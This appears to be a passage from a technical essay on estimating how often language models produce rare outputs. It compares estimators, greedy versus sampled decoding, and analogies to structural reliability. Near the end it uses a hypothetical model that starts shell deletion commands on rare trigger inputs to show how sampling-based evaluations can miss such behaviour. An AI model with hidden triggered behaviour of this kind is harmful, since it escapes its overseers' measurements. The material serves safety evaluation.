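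GA-AMLS ranks first when overestimates and underestimates count about equally, although it is practically tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD ranks first when underestimates count more, because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating could be the better kind of error for someone checking whether a dangerous output is rare enough to tolerate.

Importance sampling dropped from first place to last. The treatment of zeros probably explains much of this. At α = 2, with the ε used in the table, a single estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million target incurs a penalty of about three million. Wu and Hilton's adjustment would have replaced that zero with a small positive number. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the QLD code that had made it look worse than it was, so the two rankings don't compare exactly the same methods.

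GA-AMLS is not clearly better than QLD, even when both kinds of error count equally. It no longer won consistently once Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the noisiest reference values. It also took about 400 seconds per target on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 for QLD. Like Gaussian Logit Difference, GA-AMLS depends on an assumed tail, because it draws activations from a fitted distribution rather than from real inputs. In a test on 12 hexadecimal targets, its estimates were at least a thousand times too low for one target with the default heavy-tailed distribution and for 11 with a normal distribution.

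All these results come from small models and single-token targets. ARC points out that a developer worried about one particular token could block it with a filter.

### Temperatures 0 and 1 define different quantities

Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 would make π(x) informative again, but it would also change the quantity being estimated. If the target token has a probability of 0.001 on every input at temperature 1, and another token is always more likely, the sampled rate is 0.001 and the greedy rate is zero. If the target is instead the most likely token on one input in 1,000, with a probability of 0.3 there and almost zero elsewhere, the greedy rate is 0.001 and the sampled rate is about 0.0003.

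The greedy rate is a poor guide to the sampled rate, and vice versa. A token that is never the most probable can still have a probability of almost one half on every input, so the greedy rate can be zero while the sampled rate is nearly 50%. The most probable token must have a probability of at least one divided by the vocabulary size, so with 48,262 tokens the greedy rate can be up to 48,262 times the sampled rate. Of the three populations in the running example, the trigger population keeps its rate of one in a million under greedy decoding, while the even one has a rate of zero and, in practice, so does the uneven one.

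Greedy decoding and sampling can give very different results. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding, the training seemed to have worked, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the probability of a correct answer was above 10%.

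Sampled replies to harmful requests were also more toxic on average than greedy ones in all three models they tested. But for two other methods of making a model forget, Scholten and colleagues found that the average score over sampled answers matched the greedy score. According to *Leak@k* (2025), most tests of whether a model has forgotten something still use greedy decoding because it is deterministic and reproducible.

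Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the lower temperature is itself the subject of study. He gives two examples using true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token. In the first, the probability of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the between-input variance is 1/12. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0, which raises the variance to 1/4. Temperature 0 removes the randomness in individual answers but triples the variance between questions, so an evaluator who reads token probabilities would do better at temperature 1.

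In Miller's second example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. Three-quarters of them are above one half, so the mean score at temperature 0 is 3/4. The between-input variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the estimate noisier and shifts the value it converges to from 2/3 to 3/4.

The same shift means softmax values can't replace the yes-or-no outcome in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Suppose a target ranks first on one input in a billion but has a softmax probability of about 10⁻⁶ on typical inputs. Averaging the softmax values over 65,536 inputs could give 10⁻⁶ with a very small standard error, which would be a thousand times too high for the benchmark. Averaging over more inputs would not correct the error. If the deployed model samples at temperature 1, however, 10⁻⁶ is the correct answer.

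## Turning one problem into the other by adding noise or integrating it out

On a given input, a sampled model can have any probability between 0 and 1 of producing the target. For a greedy model, that probability is always 0 or 1, as is the probability that a structural beam fails when its load and strength are both specified. This difference depends partly on what the analyst counts as the input. A computer samples tokens with a random number generator, so if the input includes the random numbers, the sampled model's output is determined too. If an engineer specifies only the load on a beam and leaves its strength uncertain, the failure probability is between 0 and 1. An analyst can therefore rewrite either problem as the other, but the computation required varies greatly.

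### Sampling as a deterministic function of noise

One way to sample a token is to add random noise to every logit and output the token with the largest total. If the noise values ε_v are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−e^(−s)), each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. This is the Gumbel-max trick. At temperature T the noise counts T times, so the model outputs the target t when

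g(x, ε) = max_{v ≠ t} [z_v(x) + T ε_v] − [z_t(x) + T ε_t] ≤ 0.

This is an ordinary limit-state function whose input is the pair (x, ε). Setting T to zero removes the noise and leaves the greedy margin. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to write a language model as a deterministic system in which all the randomness comes from the noise variables.

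For example, suppose three tokens A, B and C have logits ln 6, ln 3 and 0 (about 1.79, 1.10 and 0), so their softmax probabilities at T = 1 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A program can generate Gumbel noise by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u) (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021, *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*). If the three draws are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the noise values are −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, and adding them to the logits gives 1.61, 2.60 and 0.37. The program outputs B because it has the highest total, although A has the highest logit.

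Averaging over all possible noise gives back the softmax. Suppose C is the target and its noise has the value s. C beats A with probability exp(−6e^(−s)) and beats B with probability exp(−3e^(−s)). Multiplying these by the density of C's own noise, e^(−s) exp(−e^(−s)), and integrating gives

P(C) = ∫ e^(−s) exp(−10e^(−s)) ds = ∫₀^∞ e^(−10w) dw = 1/10,

with w = e^(−s). For any other set of logits, Σ_v exp(z_v) / exp(z_t) takes the place of the 10, and its reciprocal is the softmax probability of the target.

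With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 50-token reply involves 2.5 million noise variables. A short formula integrates out 50,000 of them at each step, but an engineer who didn't know where this limit-state function came from would see a very large reliability problem and might not guess that such a formula exists.

A program can also sample without Gumbel noise by laying the token probabilities end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, drawing a single uniform number and outputting the token it lands on. Both methods give the same π(x), but they can disagree about what the model would have written if its input had been different and its random numbers the same. Suppose the uniform number is 0.65, which selects B in the example, and a change to the input then moves the probabilities to 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. The same number now selects A, even though B's probability has not fallen relative to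 either of the others. Gumbel noise that selected B before the change would still select B, a property that *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls counterfactual stability. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) reuses stored noise in this way to generate altered versions of students' writing. The choice of method does not affect μ, which depends only on π(x).

### One extra random number

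A simpler conversion needs only one random number, however long the reply. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of x, and count a failure if u ≤ π(x). The limit-state function is

g(x, u) = u − π(x).

A given x fails with probability π(x), so the overall failure probability is μ. Randomly drawing whether each x fails restores the sampling noise that exact probabilities had removed, but structural engineers do this on purpose when they update a failure probability after a measurement.

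Straub (2011), in *Reliability updating with equality information*, gives an example of a component under a load of 2. Its capacity r is uncertain, and it fails if r is below 2, which has a probability of 0.8%. An engineer then measures the capacity as 6, with an error that follows a standard normal distribution. The likelihood L(r) is the density of that measurement if the true capacity is r, and it is highest at r = 6. To update the distribution, the engineer can draw r from the original distribution, draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, and keep r only if u ≤ L(r). Each r is kept with probability L(r), so the kept values follow the updated distribution. Among them, the probability of failure is about 3.6 in a million.

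Surviving is a yes-or-no event with its own limit-state function, so the engineer can study it with any method built for structural failures. Straub, who credits a 1987 method by Wen and Chen as his inspiration, later developed this approach with Papaioannou under the name BUS in *Bayesian updating with structural reliability methods* (2015). When there is a lot of data, very few draws survive. BUS can then use subset simulation, which, like GA-AMLS, reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. *Sequential Bayesian diagnosis and prognosis of structural deterioration from measured structural responses* (2026) applies BUS to ageing structures.

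In general, BUS multiplies the likelihood by a constant c so that cL never exceeds 1, and cL then takes the place of π(x). In *Bayesian updating and model class selection with Subset Simulation*, DiazDelaO, Garbuno-Inigo and colleagues (2015) prove that integrating out u returns cL, and show that if c is too large, the results are biased wherever cL exceeds 1. A language model needs no such constant, because π(x) is already a probability.

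They also recommend taking logarithms, as does *Bayesian Data Integration and Model Updating in Probabilistic Digital Twins* (2026). For a language model, the limit-state function would become ln u − ln π(x). This form suits rare outputs better because u − π(x) is almost the same for inputs with probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, whereas the logarithms of those probabilities differ by 6.9. A method that moves towards failure in stages needs that difference to identify the more promising inputs.

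The conversion is exact, but it tends to produce strongly curved failure surfaces. The first-order reliability method (FORM), a standard approximation, replaces the surface with a flat one. In Straub's example, FORM gives a failure probability of about 1.4 in a million instead of 3.6. In another of his examples, the original limit-state functions are all linear, but after the conversion FORM gives a reliability index of 3.51 instead of 3.07, so its failure probability is about a fifth of the correct value.

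### Integrating out part of an engineering problem

Suppose a beam's strength is normally distributed with a mean of 147.5 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 8, and the load on it is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 6. If x includes both the strength and the load, it determines whether the beam fails. If x is only the load, the beam has an exact failure probability for each x, which is the chance that its strength is no greater than that load. This probability is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ at a load of 100 and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ at a load of 118. The averaging estimator draws loads at random and averages these probabilities.

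Statisticians call this conditional Monte Carlo. Alban, Darji and colleagues apply it to nuclear safety in *Efficient Monte Carlo methods for estimating failure probabilities*. A slow computer code simulates an accident and returns, among other things, the peak temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel. US regulations compare this with a fixed limit of 2,200°F, but a newer framework treats the cladding's capacity, the temperature it can withstand, as random too. Suppose that capacity has a triangular distribution from 1,800 to 2,600°F, with its peak at 2,200. A simulated peak temperature of 1,840°F then contributes a failure probability of exactly 0.005. Calculating this probability adds almost no computing time to the simulation.

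This is much like sampling a token. In both cases, a compute-heavy deterministic calculation is followed by a random step with a known distribution. So exact per-input probabilities are not unique to language models.

Engineers can do something similar with line sampling when no such random step is available. They first transform the inputs into independent standard normal variables. As Papaioannou and Straub (2020) explain in *Combination line sampling for structural reliability analysis*, the engineer then chooses a direction that points towards failure and draws random points on the plane through the origin perpendicular to it. From each point, the engineer follows a line in the chosen direction until g reaches zero, at distance d from the point. Position along the line is a standard normal variable, so if the line crosses the failure surface once, its failure probability is exactly Φ(−d).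 The estimate is the mean of these probabilities.

For the beam, with u₁ and u₂ as the standardised strength and load,

g = 47.5 + 8u₁ − 6u₂.

The failure surface is flat, at a distance of 47.5/√(8² + 6²) = 4.75 from the origin. Every line perpendicular to it therefore gives Φ(−4.75) ≈ 10⁻⁶, so the estimator has zero variance and one line is enough, just as one input would be in the even population. This holds for any number of input variables. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces* (2023) describes the flat surface as the most often studied example in structural reliability.

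The result depends on choosing the right direction. If the direction is 30 degrees off, the line through the origin gives about 2 × 10⁻⁸, while a line two units to one side gives 7.5 × 10⁻⁶. Papaioannou and Straub tested a version that corrects its direction as it goes, on a curved surface with a failure probability of 0.0042. With 20 lines, the relative standard error was 14% when the starting direction was about 18 degrees off and 46% when it was 45 degrees off. Counting with 20 samples would have a relative standard error of about 340%. Each line typically takes a handful of evaluations of g to find the crossing, so a fairer comparison is counting with 100 samples, which would have an error of about 154%.

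In directional simulation, the lines all start at the origin and point in random directions. *Enhanced sequential directional importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (Cheng, Papaioannou and Straub, 2024) describes how to find the distances at which each line crosses the failure surface, then use the chi distribution, which the distance from the origin follows, to calculate the exact failure probability in that direction. With two variables, the probability of lying beyond distance r in a given direction is e^(−r²/2). For the beam, this is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ in the direction pointing straight at the surface and 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ in a direction 30 degrees away. Half of all directions never reach the surface and give zero.

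The average is still one in a million, but the same beam resembles the even population under line sampling and the uneven one under directional simulation. If the failure surface were a circle of radius 5.26 around the origin, directional simulation would be the method with zero variance. The spread of per-input probabilities therefore depends on both the system and which part of the randomness the analyst integrates out. Cheng and colleagues note that directional simulation becomes inefficient with many variables, because covering the space takes a great many directions and a large share of them may not lead to failure.

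### Simulators with hidden randomness

Some engineering simulators give different results each time they run on the same input. Cao and Choe (2018), in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, study a wind turbine simulator that uses over eight million random variables in each run to generate a changing three-dimensional wind field. The turbine fails if an output Y exceeds a threshold l, so the failure probability is

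E[P(Y > l | x)],

which is the same expression as μ, with P(Y > l | x) in place of π(x).

Here, though, nobody knows P(Y > l | x). The simulator is deterministic once all eight million variables have values, just as a language model is once its Gumbel noise is fixed, but no formula integrates those variables out. The engineer has to run the same input repeatedly and count how often Y exceeds l, and this need for repeated runs also changes which inputs are most worth simulating. According to Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, simulating ten minutes of operation takes about one minute. At that speed, simulating a 50-year lifetime would take five years.

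A language model is much like the turbine when the target is a class of behaviour or an answer that follows sampled reasoning.

### Smoothed indicators

A failure indicator jumps from 0 to 1 where g crosses zero. Replacing the jump with a gradual slope produces a smoothed indicator with values between 0 and 1. These values can look like per-input probabilities, and some are, but others only measure an analyst's uncertainty.

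When g is slow to compute, engineers often fit a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation based on a limited number of runs. One common type, kriging, gives both a prediction of g(x) and a standard deviation for the error in that prediction. Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011), in *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*, use these to compute the probability that g(x) ≤ 0, which they too write as π(x). In one of their examples, this probability is 60% at a point where the system never fails. The 60% reflects uncertainty about g(x), and running the real model at that point would reduce it to zero.

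Dubourg and colleagues warn that averaging these values over x does not give the failure probability, because the average mixes the randomness of the inputs with uncertainty about the surrogate. They call this average an augmented failure probability and correct it with runs of the original model. In the earlier example, g is normally distributed with a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the true failure probability is one in a million. If a surrogate predicts g perfectly but assigns a standard deviation of 1 to its own error, the average is Φ(−9.5/√5), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is roughly ten times too high.

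The softmax is a smoothed version of the greedy indicator. When only the target and one competitor matter, the target's probability is 1/(1 + e^(g/T)), where g is the greedy margin. For an input with g = 3, this is 0.047 at T = 1, 0.0025 at T = 0.5 and about 10⁻¹³ at T = 0.1. With g = −3, the probability rises from 0.953 towards 1 as T falls from 1 to 0.1. If the decoder samples at temperature T, these probabilities are true frequencies, unlike the surrogate's values.

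When estimating a greedy model's failure rate, averaging softmax values at a lower temperature reduces the bias but also removes most of the advantage over counting failures. With the same normal distribution for g and a single competitor, the average at T = 1 is about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than 500 times the greedy rate. At T = 0.1 the average is only about 10% too high, but the smoothed indicator is so close to a yes-or-no variable that the evaluator needs about 70% as many inputs as counting would.

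### The cost of integrating exactly

The contrast between language models and engineering systems therefore depends on whether some inner source of randomness can be integrated out without extra computation. For a single sampled token it can, because the forward pass already computes every logit that the softmax needs. The nuclear example needs little extra computation. Line sampling needs several evaluations of g for each line, and no exact method is practical for the wind turbine simulator.

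A greedy model's output is deterministic, so the evaluator would have to integrate out part of the input instead. The evaluator could fix every input token except one, run the model with each candidate in the remaining position, and add up the probabilities of the candidates for which the target ranks first. This gives an exact probability between 0 and 1 for the fixed part of the input. Summing over the first word takes two passes in Wu and Hilton's distribution that begins with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", but summing over a position that could hold any of 48,262 tokens takes up to 48,262 passes.

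Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the chosen position affects whether the target ranks first. If nothing else affects it, a single sum gives μ exactly. If the position has no influence, all 48,262 passes give the same result, so they are no more informative than one pass and far less useful than passes on 48,262 independent inputs.

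## How much variance exact probabilities remove

Averaging exact output probabilities reduces variance more when a larger share of the counting estimator's variance comes from sampling outputs rather than from drawing inputs.

### Two proofs that averaging is never worse

A failure indicator Y varies for two reasons. Some inputs have a higher π(x) than others, and on any given input the model may or may not produce the target. The law of total variance adds the two parts:

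μ(1 − μ) = Var(π) + E[π(1 − π)].

The left side is the variance of an indicator with mean μ. On the right, Var(π) is the between-input variance. The other term is the within-input variance, because on input x the indicator has mean π(x) and therefore variance π(x)(1 − π(x)). The right side expands to (E[π²] − μ²) + (μ − E[π²]) = μ − μ², which equals the left side.

The averaging estimator uses π(x) in place of Y, so only Var(π) remains. The within-input variance can't be negative, so with independent inputs, averaging never has a higher variance than counting. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) gives this proof for any random quantity replaced by its conditional expectation, and includes replacing an indicator with its probability as a special case.

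*Efficient Rare-Event Simulation for Random Geometric Graphs via Importance Sampling* (Moka, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter proof. The square of a number between 0 and 1 is no larger than the number itself, so E[π²] ≤ E[π] = μ, and Var(π) ≤ μ − μ². Equality holds only if π(x) is 0 or 1 on essentially every input, as with greedy decoding. Moka and colleagues describe a similar case in their simulations of random networks. One of their estimators integrates out the number of points, and if that number is fixed in advance, the estimator is the same as counting.

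Averaging exact probabilities is a form of conditional Monte Carlo, also called Rao-Blackwellization. That name comes from a theorem that Rao published in 1945 and Blackwell in 1947, and it spread after Gelfand and Smith invoked the theorem in a 1990 paper on simulation (Robert and Roberts, 2021, *Rao-Blackwellization in the MCMC era*). The theorem concerns sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep all the information in the data about an unknown parameter. Because simulation rarely involves sufficient statistics, the statistician Charles Geyer suggested the name "averaging a conditional expectation" instead, but few people adopted it.

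Geyer's objection also matters in practice, because conditioning can increase the variance when each draw depends on the one before. An evaluator who produces inputs by repeatedly editing the same prompt therefore can't rely on the proofs above.

### The three populations

With n = 100,000 inputs, the three invented populations give very different results, although μ is one in a million in each.

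| Population | Var(π) | Relative standard error, counting | Relative standard error, averaging | Inputs for 10% error, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 316% | 0 | 1 |
| Uneven | 9.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 316% | 3.1% | 9,900 |
| Trigger | 10⁻⁶ | 316% | 316% | 100 million |

In every row, counting needs about 100 million inputs to reach 10% error. For a single-token target, both estimators take one forward pass per input, so each input count is also the number of forward passes.

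In the uneven population, one input in 100 has π(x) = 10⁻⁴. E[π²] is 0.01 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁰, and subtracting μ² = 10⁻¹² leaves 9.9 × 10⁻¹¹. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.1 × 10⁻⁸, or 3.1% of μ. The evaluator is in effect measuring the frequency of the one-in-a-hundred topic where the target is possible, rather than the frequency of a one-in-a-million output. The only remaining source of error is the number of sampled inputs on that topic, which will be about 1,000 of the 100,000, give or take 31.

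More generally, if a share s of inputs can produce the target and all of them have the same π(x), the relative standard error of averaging is √((1 − s)/(ns)), which doesn't depend on μ when s is fixed. If π(x) on the uneven population's topic fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷, μ would fall to 10⁻⁹. Averaging would still have an error of 3.1%, while the error of counting would rise to 10,000%. But if the model always produced the target on that topic, μ would be 1% and both methods would have an error of 3.1%. So the gain from averaging depends on how π(x) is spread over the inputs, and a small μ doesn't guarantee a gain.

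The spread also determines how reproducible failures are. Suppose the model has just produced the target on some input. The probability that it would do so again on a second try is r = E[π²]/μ, and the variance of averaging divided by that of counting is

(r − μ)/(1 − μ),

which is close to r − μ for a rare target. The value of r is 10⁻⁶ in the even population, 10⁻⁴ in the uneven one and 1 in the trigger one. An evaluator who has found a few failures by counting can therefore rerun those inputs to see what exact probabilities would gain. If the failures recur about one time in ten, averaging cuts the variance by a factor of ten and the standard error by a factor of about three. If they recur nearly every time, it makes almost no difference.

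The standard errors in the table are calculated from the known populations. An evaluator has to estimate them from the sample, and those estimates can be badly wrong if the sample contains none of the inputs that matter.

### Sampling several outputs per input

When exact probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator can sample K outputs for each input and use the fraction that are the target. This divides the within-input variance by K, and the variance of the estimate becomes

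(Var(π) + E[π(1 − π)]/K)/n.

K = 1 is ordinary counting, and as K grows the result approaches the averaging estimator.

In Miller's example of evenly spread probabilities, the between-input variance is 1/12 and the within-input variance is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance by 1/3, four by 1/2 and six by 5/9. No number of answers can reduce it by more than 2/3, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Reading the probability of the correct token achieves the full 2/3 with one forward pass per question.

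Miller's percentages compare tests with the same number of questions, but sampling more answers takes more computation. If every reply is 500 tokens long, four replies to a question take about 2,000 forward passes instead of 500. For a fixed total of B = nK replies, the variance is

(K·Var(π) + E[π(1 − π)])/B,

which rises with K unless all inputs have the same π(x). In Miller's example, 1,000 replies to 1,000 different questions give half the variance of four replies to each of 250 questions.

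Repeated sampling makes more sense when new inputs are scarce or expensive, as with questions that experts have to write. If a new input costs c times as much as a reply, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

K = √(c · E[π(1 − π)]/Var(π)).

In Miller's example, the within-input variance is twice the between-input variance. If writing a question costs as much as generating 50 replies, the best number of replies per question is K = √(50 × 2) = 10.

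For a rare output, K, the number of replies sampled per input, may have to be very large to match exact probabilities. In the uneven population, the within-input variance is about 10,100 times the between-input variance. The evaluator would need roughly 10,100 replies per input, or about a billion for 100,000 inputs, just to reduce the within-input part to the size of the between-input part. For a single-token target, 100,000 forward passes remove the within-input part completely. In the trigger population, repeated replies to the same input add no information.

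Miller gave no measurements of the two parts on real tests, but Wang (2025) did in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using many pairs of models. He mostly subtracted two models' scores on the same question. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from sampling answers. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, it was about a sixth of the sampling error. Averaging 36 answers per task in that comparison would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size.

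These figures probably overstate the benefit for someone estimating a single model's failure rate. The same questions tend to be difficult for both models in a comparison, so subtracting their scores cancels much of the between-question variance and makes sampling noise a larger share of what remains. On HumanEval, another programming test, Wang found that averaging reduced the standard error from 6% to 4% for an unpaired comparison, but from 4% to between 1% and 2% for a paired one. The tests also measure fairly common outcomes, so they don't show how one-in-a-million outputs are spread over inputs.

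### Using exact probabilities along a sampled reply

Exact next-token probabilities can also reduce the variance of estimates of quantities that depend on a whole reply. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) use them to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two models are. The KL divergence of model p from model q is the average of ln(p(y)/q(y)) over texts y that p generates. Developers use it during training to stop a model from drifting too far from an earlier version.

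The usual estimator samples texts from p and averages this log ratio. Amini and colleagues also sample texts from p, but at each position they compute the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then add these up. Each sampled token still affects the text that follows, but its log ratio no longer enters the estimate. The extra arithmetic is small compared with computing the logits. Their estimates, like the true divergence, are never negative, whereas the usual estimator sometimes gives negative values.

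One experiment measured the divergence between a version of GPT-2 trained to write positive film reviews and the model before that training. It used 512 prompts, each the first two to eight tokens of a review, and 4,000 continuations per prompt. Both estimators gave an average divergence of 6.76. Estimates from one continuation per prompt had a standard deviation of 0.16 with the usual estimator and 0.11 with the one that uses exact probabilities, so the variance fell by about half. With ten continuations, the standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.03.

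The lower variance also seemed to help in training. The researchers trained 18 models with each estimator and identified those with the best available trade-offs between positive reviews and a small divergence. Of these, 76% came from the runs that used exact next-token distributions. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), language model training is only beginning to use this technique explicitly. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) applies it to entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model's predictions are, and finds that two to four sampled continuations are enough for a stable estimate.

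Amini and colleagues also presented a theorem that their estimator never has a higher variance than the usual one. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, disproved it with a counterexample that uses two-token texts. Model p writes "ax" or "bx" with probability 1/2 each. Model q writes each of these with probability 1/4 and "bz" with probability 1/2. Both of p's texts have a log ratio of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the usual estimator always gives the correct value and has zero variance. The position-by-position estimator gives 0.14 if the text begins with "a" and 1.24 if it begins with "b". These average to 0.69, but its variance is above zero.

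The theorem does not apply because the estimator conditions each term on a different part of the text. In the example, the log ratios of the first and second tokens cancel, but replacing them separately means they no longer do. The averaging estimator for μ conditions once, on the whole input, so the proofs above still hold for it.

The counterexample seems unusual in practice. When Re and colleagues repeated the film review experiment, the standard deviation fell from 3.32 to 2.05. These figures are probably for single prompts, since averaging over 512 prompts would make them about 23 times smaller. Across all their pairs of models, the usual estimator had the lower variance on 1.5% of 4,096 prompts, but for one pair it did on 12.3%.

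They also estimated how often a phrase appears anywhere in a model's output, which the formula for a fixed string at the start of a reply doesn't cover. At every position in a sampled text, they treated the preceding text as the input and computed the exact probability that the phrase would begin there, then added up these probabilities. They did this for 7,647 phrases of one to six words, using GPT-2.

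With 4,000 samples, averaging exact probabilities gave a relative standard error of 20% or less for 79.7% of the phrases, compared with 11.4% for counting. Including the extra passes needed to check a phrase, the median phrase took 1.24% of the computation that counting would take. Phrases of seven or more tokens never appeared in 4 million samples, but averaging exact probabilities gave an estimate for every one.

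The 1.24% figure covers only the 3,700 phrases whose results were stable enough to compare, all taken from ordinary English texts. Such a phrase probably has a small chance of following each of many different partial texts, so it resembles the uneven population more than the trigger population. The method also estimates the expected number of occurrences, which exceeds the chance of at least one occurrence if the model tends to repeat the phrase.

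Exact probabilities removed much less variance when the event depended on the whole text. Re and colleagues used the children's story model from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* to estimate the probability that a story's readability score falls within a given range. Integrating out only the final token reduced the variance by a median of 8%, presumably because the earlier tokens had usually determined the score already. Adding a trained predictor of the outcome raised the reduction to about 12%.

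### One pass covers every single-token target

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same 100,000 passes give an estimate of μ for each of the 50,000 single-token targets. The evaluator can calculate every estimate and its standard error from two running totals per token, one of π(x) and one of π(x)², without storing all 5 billion probabilities.

Counting can also cover all the tokens in one run, but each sampled token adds a hit for only one target. The 100,000 hits are spread over 50,000 targets, and most go to common tokens. Averaging gives even the rarest token a positive estimate under plain sampling, although that estimate may be poor if the token's probability is concentrated on a few inputs.

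All these estimates use the same inputs, so their errors are correlated. If the sample contains too many programming questions, the estimates for many programming tokens will be too high. The saving generally doesn't extend to longer strings, because each needs its own scoring pass for the tokens it doesn't share with the others.

### Averaging logarithms gives the wrong quantity

Software usually reports log-probabilities, so estimating μ requires exponentiating each one before averaging over inputs. Averaging the logs first and then exponentiating gives the geometric mean of π(x), while μ is the ordinary mean. If three inputs have probabilities of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸, the geometric mean is 10⁻⁶ and the ordinary mean is 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, about 34 times higher. Averaging logs is correct for the KL divergence, which is defined as an average of log ratios.

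The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean, and the gap grows with the spread of π(x). Suppose π(x) is log-normal and ln π(x) has a variance of 4.5. The geometric mean is e^(−4.5/2) ≈ 0.105 times μ, so if μ is one in a million, averaging the logarithms and exponentiating gives about one in ten million. About 14% of inputs have a π(x) above μ, but they contribute about 86% of μ, and taking logarithms greatly reduces their influence.

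Adding more inputs doesn't correct the geometric mean's error, and its smaller standard error makes it look more reliable than the ordinary mean. With 100,000 inputs, its relative standard error is about 0.7%, compared with 3.0% for the ordinary mean. Multiplying the geometric mean by e^(4.5/2) would correct it, but only if π(x) is log-normal.

The geometric mean does worse on the uneven population. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single input with π(x) = 0 makes the geometric mean zero. If the software silently drops such inputs, the result is 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times too high. If plain sampling gives those inputs a probability of 10⁻¹² instead of zero, the geometric mean is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹², which is roughly 800,000 times too low.

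The evaluator should exponentiate each log-probability first and then take the mean. For very improbable strings, where the exponentials could round to zero, a standard rearrangement avoids the problem. With ℓ_i for the log-probability on input i and a for the largest of them,

ln μ̂ = a + ln[(1/n) Σ exp(ℓ_i − a)].

The largest term in the sum is then exactly 1, and any term that still rounds to zero is too small to affect the estimate.

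## What exact probabilities cannot reveal about inputs that were not drawn

Averaging exact probabilities worked well on the uneven population because the sample contained many inputs on the topic that mattered. If the inputs that matter are much rarer, the sample may contain none of them. Exact values for the other inputs can then make a wrong estimate look extremely precise.

### A trigger that the sample misses

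Suppose the model that writes shell commands has a one-in-ten-million chance of starting a deletion command on almost any input. On one particular kind of input, which makes up one in a million, it always starts one. The overall probability is

μ = 0.999999 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶ × 1 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶,

and the trigger inputs account for ten-elevenths of it.

If an evaluator draws 100,000 inputs, the chance that none is a trigger is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1), about 90%. In that case every computed probability is 10⁻⁷, so the average is also 10⁻⁷, which is one-eleventh of μ. The estimated standard error is zero because the values don't vary. The true standard error, calculated from the whole population, is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, nearly three times μ.

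Most of the remaining samples contain exactly one trigger, which gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁵, or nine times too high. The estimator is still unbiased because these occasional overestimates balance the frequent underestimates, but no single run of this size can give an estimate close to μ.

Counting failures would most likely produce no hits, but an evaluator who sees none would normally report an upper bound as well as the estimate of zero. If μ were 3 × 10⁻⁵, a sample of 100,000 would produce no hits only 5% of the time, so 3 × 10⁻⁵ is a 95% upper bound. That is 27 times the actual value of μ, but the bound is correct because μ lies below it. At ChatGPT's reported volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, the true number of deletion commands would be about 2,750 a day, compared with 250 from the averaging estimate and at most 75,000 from the upper bound.

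### A limit on every upper bound

A better analysis of the exact probabilities can't produce a lower upper bound that is equally reliable. Suppose a formula turns n exact probabilities into an upper bound U that is guaranteed to be at least μ in a share 1 − δ of samples, whatever the population (δ = 0.05 for 95% confidence).

Take one population in which π(x) is 10⁻⁷ on every input, and another that is the same except that a share s of its inputs are triggers with π(x) = 1. A sample from the population with triggers contains none of them with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Such a sample looks exactly like one from the population without triggers, so the formula must return the same U for both. If that U were below s, it would be too low for the population with triggers, where μ is greater than s. The formula would then break its promise unless (1 − s)ⁿ ≤ δ. U must therefore be at least as large as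 every s for which (1 − s)ⁿ > δ, which means

U ≥ 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

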